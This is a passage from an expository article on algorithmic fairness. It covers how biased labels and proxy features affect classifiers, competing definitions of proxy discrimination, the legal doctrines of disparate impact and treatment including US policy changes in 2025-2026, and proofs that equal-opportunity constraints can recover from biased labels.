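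They corrupted the training data in two ways but left the test data unchanged. To create label bias, they changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the group's records. They withheld the protected attribute from the models and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

To measure how strong the proxies were, they trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table below reports unfairness as the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's. They used logistic regression for the tabular datasets and neural networks for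 the image datasets.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped | Gap, group omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Crime (violence in US communities), race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Adult (income), sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
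| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| German (credit risk), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Ceccon and colleagues flipped every favorable label belonging to women in Adult and to non-white people in Folktables. The gap rose from 0.08 to 0.55 on Adult, where the proxies for sex are strong, but only from 0.05 to 0.09 on Folktables, where the proxies for race are weak. The share of labels flipped does not explain the difference, since it was smaller in Adult (about 4%, the women with high incomes) than in Folktables (about 6%, the employed non-white people).

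The datasets differ in many other ways, so a second experiment is better evidence. Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute from Adult and from Folktables, training a new model each time. As the proxies weakened, label flips widened the gap less. The change was larger on Adult, where the proxies were stronger to begin with.

Biased labels can do harm even when the gap between groups' true positive rates is small. On Adult, the model's true positive rate fell from 53% to 5% for women but only from 61% to 60% for men. The features separated the sexes so well that the model could apply the false labels to women alone. On Compas, where the favorable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend, the features separated the races poorly, and the harm spread to both groups. The true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for African-American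 defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, so the gap hardly changed. With another type of model, a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero, which satisfied equal opportunity exactly even though no one in either group received a correct favorable prediction.

Leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data had much less effect than flipping its labels. Removing all the women from Adult raised the gap to 0.21, but most of the other gaps changed little, and four of them shrank. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasized underrepresentation in training data. They add that omitting the group may even be better than including it when the labels are slightly biased, but the evidence for this is weak. With 20% of the labels flipped, omission produced a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but the improvement was larger than its standard deviation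 only for marital status. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

The rise on Folktables in the table is also about as large as the standard deviation of 0.04, and neither that rise nor the changes on Compas are statistically significant. Ceccon and colleagues' "unbiased" test data is a random sample of the original dataset, including any discrimination it already contained, so the experiments measure only the effect of added bias. The models had no fairness constraint, so the results do not show whether one would have stopped the proxies from doing harm.

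### How a parity constraint can reward proxies

In the loan example, constraining the model to give both groups the same average rate would have worked. Salary is unrelated to race there, so only the term $r x_2$ makes the averages differ. The constraint forces the coefficient of $x_2$ to zero, and the model recovers the fair clerk's formula. But if non-white applicants also earned less, the fair rates would differ between the groups, and a model without race as an input could equalize the averages only by changing the weights on its features. It might give a discount to everyone in the mostly non-white neighborhood, including its white residents.

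In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) study this problem in methods that use the protected attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. These methods appeal to developers because they are meant to produce similar outcomes across groups without treating anyone differently because of their group.

Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates. In the simulated data, past employers had hired solely on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring, but women's hair was longer on average. The researchers then applied a published method that reduces the correlation between predictions and sex. The resulting model nearly equalized the hiring rates of men and women by favoring long hair. It rejected several women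 with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted some men with less experience because theirs was long.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a model scores candidates by their years of experience plus $c$ points for each centimeter of hair, and women's hair is on average 10 cm longer (an invented figure). For men and women to have the same average score,

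$$5 + 10c = 11, \qquad c = 0.6$$

where hair length counts from the men's average. A woman with 12 years of experience and hair 5 cm shorter than the average man's scores 9. A man with 8 years and hair 10 cm longer than average scores 14 and gets the job ahead of her. If the sexes differed by only 5 cm, $c$ would have to be 1.2. A weaker proxy needs a larger weight to close the same gap.

Even if women's fewer chances to gain experience justify a preference for them here, hair length is a poor way to favor them, because it helps some men and hurts some of the most qualified women. The example also shows that premise (d) in the argument for fairness constraints can fail, since the model judges each person partly by a proxy for sex even though the groups' hiring rates are nearly equal.

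Stronger proxies remove the errors, but the model can still use group membership. If the features determine the protected attribute exactly, so that $a = g(x)$ for some function $g$, then any rule $f(x, a)$ is equivalent to $f(x, g(x))$. A model can therefore apply a separate threshold to each group without receiving the attribute. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity, so a sufficiently powerful method will tend to reconstruct them. They also point out that developers have a bad incentive to add features that predict the protected attribute, because these can improve such a method's results even if they are irrelevant to the outcome.

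Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in real records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program at a large American university. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The remaining features were weak proxies for gender, and a classifier that used them to predict it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The constrained method rejected 43 applicants in the test data whom an unconstrained model would have admitted. Five of them were women, the group the constraint was supposed to help, and all five had features more typical of male applicants. Many of those who gained were men with features more typical of women.

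Field of study is a common input in admissions models. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes how a fair learning method from which gender is withheld can reach demographic parity by favoring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts women who apply to study machine learning at a disadvantage.

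Lipton and colleagues argue that it is better to use the attribute openly and set a threshold for each group. This preserves the order of candidates within a group, and a developer can set the thresholds so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. In the admissions data, the unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constrained method could raise this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%. The comparison is a strong argument against hiding the attribute if the goal is demographic parity, but it does not settle whether parity is the right goal or whether the law permits separate thresholds.

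Other fairness constraints can also distort a fair hiring process. Grabowicz and colleagues reran a modified version of the hair-length simulation and compared each method's predictions with the fair decisions, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. The method that Lipton and colleagues had tested scored 0.18. Constraints that equalized one type of error between the sexes did better, with 0.57 for false positives and 0.84 for false negatives, but they still moved the model away from decisions that had been fair to begin with. (A method that trains with the attribute and then removes its influence scored 1.)

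### Equal by race and by sex, but not by both

Premise (d) can also fail without any proxy, when a constraint looks at protected attributes one at a time. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two races and two sexes. With 100 applicants in each combination, it looks like this:

| | Men | Women | Approval rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
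| **Black** | 100 approvals | 0 approvals | 50% |
| **White** | 0 approvals | 100 approvals | 50% |
| **Approval rate by sex** | 50% | 50% | |

The model bases its decisions only on race and sex. It rejects every Black woman and every white man, yet it satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex. If half of the people in each race-sex group deserve approval, it also satisfies equal opportunity on each attribute, because it approves half of the deserving applicants of each race and each sex.

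No ordinary lender would write such a rule, but training might produce milder versions of it. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, looked for them in four datasets on crime, law students, school performance and income. They trained models to equalize false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then searched for combinations of attributes on which the rates still differed, and often found substantial differences. They measured these on the training data, so the results don't show how the models would perform on new people.

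Imposing the constraint on every combination of protected attributes quickly becomes impractical, because $d$ yes-or-no attributes can be combined in $2^d$ ways, which is more than a million for 20 attributes. A developer also cannot demand equality for every conceivable set of people, because one such set consists of exactly those whom the model gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the search to subgroups that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define. They weight each violation by the subgroup's size, which makes the estimates more reliable but allows large differences in very small subgroups.

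The 2017 paper proves that even this limited search for the worst-treated subgroup is as hard as a standard learning problem for which no efficient method is known to work in every case. Common approximations do well in practice, however. The researchers built a training procedure in which, over thousands of rounds, one algorithm searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and another adjusts the model to reduce it. They tested it on records of 1,994 American communities, with 18 protected attributes that mostly describe racial composition. Always predicting low crime gives an error rate of 30%. The most accurate model they reported had an error rate of about 12% and a weighted violation of 0.025, which could mean a difference of 50 percentage points in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the data. Removing the violations that the search could find raised the error rate to about 21%.

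## Telling a discriminatory proxy from a legitimate predictor

A lender that wants to keep proxies for race out of its model must first decide which features are proxies. Correlation with race is a poor guide. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of a genetic test for the variant that causes sickle cell anemia. The results correlate with race, but a model that uses them to predict who will develop the disease is not using them to infer anyone's race. The correlation also depends on where one measures it. A feature might be uncorrelated with race across Georgia but strongly correlated with it in Atlanta. And nearly every useful feature correlates at least weakly with some protected attribute, so banning every correlated feature would leave a model with very few useful ones.

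### Three hard cases

Researchers have proposed several stricter definitions, and they give different answers in three cases (all the numbers are invented).

The loan example from the previous section becomes harder if the neighborhood matters for a good reason. Suppose the loans are mortgages and houses in some neighborhoods flood more often, so even the fair clerk charges 0.3 percentage points more per unit of the neighborhood variable. The discriminating clerk adds the same racial penalty as before, and neighborhood and race again have a correlation of 0.8. A model trained on this clerk's rates without race as an input therefore gives neighborhood a weight of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1.

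A fire department promotes the candidates with the highest scores on an exam. The exam tests knowledge the job requires, and the department counts everyone's score the same way, but fewer Black candidates pass.

A company's managers give men and women alike one point toward promotion for each year of continuous employment. Parental leave restarts the count, and women take more of it. Uninterrupted years are some evidence of how current a person's skills are, but suppose a fair process would give only 0.4 points for each.

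| | Zip code | Promotion exam | Continuous employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute | Race | Race | Sex |
| Strength of correlation with the attribute | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Weight in a fair process | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Weight in a model trained without the attribute | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in a model trained with the attribute | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

### Capacity and use

Tschantz distinguishes a feature's *capacity* (how well it can predict the protected attribute) from its *use* (whether it affects the model's output). A photograph has the capacity to reveal skin color, but a program that unlocks a phone might not use that information.

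Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require both. They look inside the model for an intermediate computation, a quantity $V$ that the program works out from its inputs on the way to a decision. $V$ is a perfect proxy for the attribute $A$ if each determines the other, meaning that there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that

$$\Pr(A = f(V)) = \Pr(V = g(A)) = 1$$

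$V$ has influence if changing it while keeping everything else fixed can change the output. *Proxy use* occurs when the same $V$ both is a proxy and has influence.

Race must also predict the proxy because a model's inputs, taken together, usually predict race, so a one-way test would flag most models. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the white ones, its program in effect computes whether the applicant lives in a white area, which is proxy use. If it lends in one white and one Black zip code because both are suburban, it still uses zip code, but living in a suburb does not predict race here.

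Looking only at outcomes can miss proxy use. In another of their examples, a bank hides its redlining by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and are unlikely to accept one. Offers are then unrelated to race, but the program still computes a proxy for race and uses it to decide who gets an offer.

Perfect proxies are rare, so a practical test needs thresholds. For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, let $V$ be any sum of the model's weighted inputs, each counted in full or in part, and define

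$$\text{association} = \frac{\text{Cov}(V,A)^2}{\text{Var}(V)\,\text{Var}(A)}, \qquad \text{influence} = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

Suppose an auditor sets the thresholds at 0.5 for association and 0.1 for influence. The zip code term exceeds both, with an association of 0.8² = 0.64 and an influence of 1.21/2.21 = 0.55. The exam and continuous employment each have an influence of 1, because each is the only input to its model, but their associations are 0.09 and 0.16, below the threshold. If the auditor lowered the association threshold to 0.05, all three would exceed both thresholds.

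Finding that a model uses a proxy does not show whether that use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that decision to human judges, who might accept a particular use as a business necessity.

### Intervening on the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. Someone labels one of the protected attribute's effects a proxy, $V$, on the grounds that it should not affect the prediction. The model then has no proxy discrimination based on $V$ if, for all values $v$ and $v'$,

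$$P(\hat Y \mid do(V=v)) = P(\hat Y \mid do(V=v'))$$

The *do* stands for an intervention. We imagine the same employees with and without parental leave, and trace the consequences through to the prediction. Comparing employees who took leave with those who did not would mix the effect of leave with every other difference between the two groups.

Suppose the company labels parental leave a proxy for sex, and taking leave shortens anyone's continuous record by three years. The model has no input for leave, but leave still lowers an employee's score by three points, which is proxy discrimination. One remedy is to give the model the leave records and have it add three points for anyone who took leave, which cancels the loss.

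If the lender labels zip code a proxy, intervening on it changes the interest rate by 1.1 points per unit. Deleting zip code solves the problem, provided zip code does not affect any of the other inputs.

Whether promoting by exam score counts as discrimination depends entirely on how the fire department labels the exam. It is proxy discrimination if the department calls the exam a proxy, but there is nothing to correct if the department calls it a *resolving variable*, one that race influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. The standard example of a resolving variable is the choice of department in admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women were admitted at a lower rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments, although within departments their rate was slightly higher. People who regard the choice of department as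 free will accept it as an explanation for the overall gap.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes toward such cases. A skeptic distrusts every causal path from the protected attribute to the prediction unless a resolving variable justifies it. A benevolent observer accepts every path except those that run through a proxy.

### Comparing weights

An auditor can run the *omitted-variable test* without a causal graph by training one model without the protected attribute and another with it. If a feature's weight shrinks when the attribute is included, the feature was acting as a proxy for it. Here the weight on zip code falls from 1.1 to 0.3 while the other two weights stay the same, so the auditor attributes the difference of 0.8 to race.

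Under a similar definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, proxy discrimination occurs when a feature is useful because of its link to the protected attribute. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely, so a model without data on sex might charge part-time workers less because more of them are women.

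Induced discrimination compares the model with a fair process instead of with another model. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, introduced the idea, and Grabowicz and colleagues later stated it for biased training data. Let $Y_{x,a}$ be the decision that results from setting the features to $x$ and the protected attribute to $a$, and let $U_{x,a}$ be the corresponding fair decision. A feature associated with the attribute carries induced discrimination if, for some change in that feature from $x$ to $x'$,

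$$E[Y_{x',a} - Y_{x,a}] \ne E[U_{x',a} - U_{x,a}]$$

In a linear model, this means the feature's weight differs from its fair weight. The difference is 0.8 for zip code, zero for the exam and 0.6 for continuous employment.

The formula for induced discrimination covers more than what it is meant to describe, which is the use of a feature as a stand-in for a protected attribute. The managers in the example may overvalue long service without considering anyone's sex, but their rule still satisfies the formula because continuous employment is correlated with sex and has the wrong weight.

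| Does the definition find a discriminatory proxy? | Zip code | Promotion exam | Continuous employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone | Yes | Yes, weakly | Yes, weakly |
| Proxy use, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 | Yes | No | No |
| Intervention on the proxy | Yes, the whole weight of 1.1 | Only if someone labels the exam a proxy | Yes, if someone labels parental leave a proxy |
| Omitted-variable test | Yes, 0.8 of the 1.1 | No | No |
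| Induced discrimination (changed weight) | Yes, 0.8 of the 1.1 | No | Yes, 0.6 of the 1 |

There is a proxy in the zip code case under all five definitions, but only the two that compare weights separate the racial penalty from the flood risk. Those two give different results for continuous employment because the omitted-variable test takes the managers' decisions as given. Those decisions depend only on the employment record, so adding sex to the model explains nothing more. A rule that is unfair to women but applied equally to everyone always passes this test.

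Relying on the exam can still be indirect discrimination even if its fair weight is unchanged. In the scheme of Grabowicz and colleagues, it would be if Black candidates scored lower because they had less access to study materials and the law judged that reason unfair.

### Objections to the definitions

People can disagree about a causal graph, and a different graph may lead to a different conclusion. Requiring a proxy to be an effect of the protected attribute also excludes some obvious proxies. In an example Tschantz discusses, an employer wants to avoid workers with high health care costs, so it asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. By the causal definition, an applicant's answer is not a proxy for health care costs, even though the employer uses it as one.

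Kilbertus and colleagues answer the first complaint well by pointing out that doing without a graph does not remove the problem. They prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, features, labels and predictions can determine in general whether a model's use of the attribute is justified by resolving variables. Two different causal structures can produce identical data, and the same model can be discriminatory under one and not the other. Drawing a graph at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), also presents tools for checking how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes if unmeasured causes affect the variables by a given amount.

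Proxy use avoids the dispute because it depends only on what happens inside the model, which a developer can inspect. It therefore does not account for what happened before the data reached the model, such as the effect of parental leave on an employment record.

Another objection to causal methods, from Grabowicz and colleagues, is that they can designate a path as fair without limiting how much influence passes along it. For example, a lender might declare the path through zip code fair because flood risk is a legitimate reason to consider the neighborhood. Without a limit, the lender can keep the full weight of 1.1, including the racial penalty.

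The omitted-variable test has a weakness, which Tschantz demonstrates with two features that are identical to each other and to the label. Ridge regression, a common method that penalizes large weights, gives a feature a weight of 1 when it is used alone and 0.5 when both are used. An auditor who starts with feature A and then adds B will see A's weight fall and conclude that A was a proxy for B, while one who starts with B will conclude the reverse. Knowing which variable is the protected attribute doesn't fully solve this, because a legitimate feature that closely tracks race would also lose weight when race is added. Ordinary least squares avoids the problem because it has no such penalty, although its estimates become very noisy when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. When the correlation is perfect, an auditor can only use knowledge of the subject to tell which variable is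 the proxy.

Removing a proxy can also remove legitimate information. In the mortgage example, a model that keeps zip code at a weight of 1.1 has a cross-loss of 0.64, as before. Deleting zip code removes its information about flood risk, which produces an error of 0.3² = 0.09. Deletion is better here, but if flooding justified a weight of 1, deletion would produce an error of 1, while keeping the proxy would still produce 0.64.

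Yeom and colleagues respond by letting the auditor exempt an input whose use is justified and search for proxies in the rest of the model. In one of the two law enforcement datasets they tested, the strongest proxy left after exempting a single input was much weaker than the strongest one before, so that input accounted for much of the problem. Exempting a feature helps when the whole feature is legitimate. Zip code in the mortgage example is only partly legitimate, and exempting it would excuse the racial penalty too. Reducing its weight to 0.3 would be better than deleting or exempting it.

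To do that, the lender must know the fair weight, which is usually as hard to observe as fair data. Insurers' claims data might show how much weight flood risk should get, but it is much harder to say how much weight an uninterrupted career would get at a fair company. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that proxy discrimination is a matter of degree. He doubts that regulators can use the concept alone to decide which features to prohibit.

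### Where the law draws the line

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Deliberately using a proxy also counts, so a bank that refuses loans in Black neighborhoods to avoid Black borrowers cannot defend itself by pointing out it never asked about race.

*Disparate impact* covers practices that look neutral but harm one group disproportionately without adequate justification. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the company required a high school diploma for jobs in which, according to Yeom and colleagues, the diploma had little to do with competence. An employer can defend a practice by showing *business necessity*. Under a common rule of thumb in employment, a success rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's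 is a warning sign of disparate impact.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. On the captain's exam, 37.5% of Black candidates passed, compared with 64% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. A group of firefighters, most of them white, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself disparate treatment. The city could justify that only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact, and it lacked that evidence.

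The Court held that a racial gap in the scores was not enough to invalidate the exam, but it did not need to decide why the gap existed. Grabowicz and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they cite the case as one in which the court found a fair relationship between an exam and race.

Business necessity is an awkward standard for machine learning because a learning algorithm selects features because they predict the outcome. Several legal scholars whom Tschantz cites therefore expect employers to have little trouble defending their models. Grimmelmann and Westreich, however, would require an employer to show that its model's scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it. Under their proposal, the company in the third case could not defend its rule just by showing that people with unbroken records had received more promotions.

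European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but draws the line in a different place. Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination does not require intent, and that a criterion can be directly discriminatory if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. In the *Dekker* case, the European Court of Justice held that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination. The classification matters because an employer can try to justify indirect discrimination as proportionate but generally has no such defense to direct discrimination.

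Weerts and colleagues propose a two-part test for algorithms, based on Tschantz's distinction. The model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the attribute, and it must apply that criterion to someone's disadvantage. They present the test as a guide to the clearest cases because the courts have not been consistent. Zip codes, exam scores and employment records would probably fail the first part. Men take parental leave too, so an interrupted employment record is less tightly connected to sex than pregnancy is, and a claimant would more likely have to argue indirect discrimination.

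### American policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." Agencies have since withdrawn rules and stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

The change most directly affects lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the main regulation under it. From 1977, that regulation stated that Congress had intended lenders to face an "effects test," meaning disparate-impact liability. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), reverses this and provides that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability. It was published on April 22, 2026, and took effect 90 days later.

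The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The agency says the Act has no language about the effects of a lender's actions, unlike the statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. It also fears that the old rule led some lenders to consider race when designing their policies, to avoid liability. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

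Other agencies have moved in the same direction:

| Agency | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Announced in June that it was rescinding the disparate-impact part of its civil rights regulations |
| Education Department | Rescinded its rule in July and now counts only intentional discrimination |
| Federal Trade Commission | Had ended enforcement of disparate-impact claims by August |
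| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review |

The entries come, in order, from Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026), and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

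None of this abolishes disparate-impact liability altogether. An agency can change its own regulations and enforcement, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. As the CFPB acknowledges in its rule, the Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and under the Fair Housing Act, and a plurality of justices did so for the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims.

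Employees could therefore still bring disparate-impact claims against the exam or the continuous-employment rule, although they can expect less help from the federal government. Mortgage applicants could still challenge the use of zip code under the Fair Housing Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says the change is likely to matter most for other kinds of credit, such as credit cards, personal loans, car loans and some small business loans, and notes that state laws recognizing disparate impact still apply. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB now reads it, provides no remedy if a credit card model has picked up a racial penalty through zip code without anyone intending it.

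The courts may not accept that reading. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations sued to overturn the changes, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such suit.

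## Fairness constraints checked against biased labels

A lender or employer testing its model for unfairness has to choose what to compare the model's decisions with. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare them with the recorded labels, so they depend on premise (a), that the labels are what fair decisions would have been. When some labels are wrong, the outcome depends on whether a model can tell them from the correct ones.

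### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the features identify the qualified ones exactly. Past evaluators judged group A correctly but recorded 20 of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. The records therefore list 30 qualified and 70 unqualified applicants in group B.

In the random version of this example, the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated to the features, so a model can't distinguish the 20 from the other 30 and has to treat all 50 alike. In the marked version, the 20 all come from one district whose applicants the evaluators distrusted. The district is a proxy, and a model can reproduce the records perfectly by rejecting group B's qualified applicants who live there.

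| | Perfect model, group A | Perfect model, group B | Copying model, group A | Copying model, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate on the records | 50/50 | 30/30 | 50/50 | 30/30 |
| False positive rate on the records | 0/50 | 20/70 | 0/50 | 0/70 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Share of truly qualified people approved | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The perfect model approves exactly the people who are really qualified. Checked against the records, it satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because it approves 20 of the 70 people in group B who are recorded as unqualified. Those 20 are qualified, but the evaluators mislabeled them. A developer who required equalized odds on these records would have to discard the model.

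The copying model is possible only in the marked version. It passes both criteria and makes no errors on the records, so training would select it with or without a constraint. But it approves only 60% of group B's qualified applicants.

Demographic parity doesn't use the labels and gives a different result. The perfect model passes, and the copying model fails by 20 percentage points. The better model passes here only because the groups are equally qualified. If group B had just 30 qualified applicants, the copying model would be perfect but would still fail the parity test.

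Enforcing parity would not fix the marked version either. To reach 50 approvals in group B, the model would have to approve 20 of the 70 people with unfavorable labels, and the records give no basis for choosing among them. A random choice would add about six qualified people and 14 unqualified ones.

A constraint can help in the random version. With 20 wrong labels, ordinary training still finds the perfect model, because approving all 50 qualified people in group B produces 20 recorded errors and rejecting them produces 30. With 30 wrong labels, approving them produces 30 errors and rejecting them produces 20, so ordinary training rejects the whole group. Under equal opportunity, a model that approves none of the recorded positives in group B must also approve none in group A, which adds 50 errors to avoid 10. The constrained learner therefore still approves the qualified people in both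 groups.

### When equal opportunity finds the best classifier

Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels but did not test whether a fairness constraint would have helped. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that an equal opportunity constraint can help even when the features don't perfectly predict the labels.

In their model, group B makes up a share $r$ of the population. Each group has a best classifier, the most accurate possible rule based on the features, and the two rules may differ. If one rule were best for both groups, a learner could take it from group A's clean data. A process then biases group B's records in two steps. It first keeps each person with a favorable true label with probability $\beta_{pos}$ and each person with an unfavorable one with probability $\beta_{neg}$. It then changes each remaining favorable label to an unfavorable one with probability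 $\nu$.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The best classifiers approve the same share of each group, and the groups have equal base rates.
- The best classifier is wrong about each person with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, regardless of the person's group or features.
- The bias process ignores the features, so the wrong labels are random within group B.
- The learner knows each person's group, or can infer it from the features.
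- The learner has unlimited data.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the best classifier approves half of them with an error of $\eta = 0.4$. The records include everyone, but 25% of group B's favorable labels have been flipped.

| | Best classifier approves: recorded favorable | Best classifier approves: recorded unfavorable | Best classifier rejects: recorded favorable | Best classifier rejects: recorded unfavorable |
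|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Group B, true labels | 300 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Group B, after the flips | 225 | 275 | 150 | 350 |

After the flips, unfavorable labels outnumber favorable ones even among the people in group B whom the best classifier approves. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects everyone in group B, which reduces recorded errors by 50. Equal opportunity would then require rejecting everyone in group A too, which would add 100 recorded errors. The best classifier has fewer recorded errors than one that rejects everyone, so the constrained learner selects the best classifier.

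It can do so only because the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records. Random flips remove the same proportion of favorable labels from people the classifier approves as from people it rejects, so the true positive rate stays at 60% in both groups (300/500 in group A and 225/375 in group B). But the flips also add unfavorable labels among people the classifier approves, so its false positive rate is 40% in group A and 44% in group B, which violates equalized odds.

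The rest of the proof shows that no other permitted classifier does better on the records. Blum and Stangl take any pair of rules, one for each group, that satisfies equal opportunity. They adjust it, without adding recorded errors, until each rule differs from the best one only by rejecting too many people or only by approving too many. Because the true positive rates must be equal, both rules differ from the best ones by the same amount. The number of recorded errors changes linearly with that amount, so its minimum lies at an end of the range. The only remaining candidates are the best classifier, a rule that rejects everyone and a rule that approves everyone.

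The best classifier beats both of the others if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{neg}\right] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)\beta_{neg} - \eta\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu)\right] > 0$$

The first inequality rules out rejecting everyone, and the second rules out approving everyone. Group A contributes the term with $1-r$, so recovery is easier when group A is large. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below 1/3, both inequalities hold no matter how many labels the process flips or records it drops, as long as it doesn't flip or drop all of them.

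### How many flipped labels are too many

When no records are missing, $\beta_{pos} = \beta_{neg} = 1$ and the second inequality always holds. The first becomes a limit on the share of group B's favorable labels that can be wrong:

$$\nu < \frac{1-2\eta}{2r(1-\eta)}$$

Ordinary training has a lower limit. It approves the right people in group B only while most of them have favorable recorded labels, which requires $(1-\eta)(1-\nu) > 1/2$, or

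$$\nu < \frac{1-2\eta}{2(1-\eta)}$$

The constraint therefore multiplies the limit by $1/r$. If group B is half the population and $\eta = 0.4$, ordinary training fails once more than 1/6 of group B's favorable labels are flipped, and the constrained learner fails once more than 1/3 are flipped. The table gives the limits for other cases.

| Error of the best classifier | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity, group B is half the population | Equal opportunity, group B is a quarter |
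|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Any share below 100% | Any share below 100% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% | 75% | Any share below 100% |
| 0.4 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

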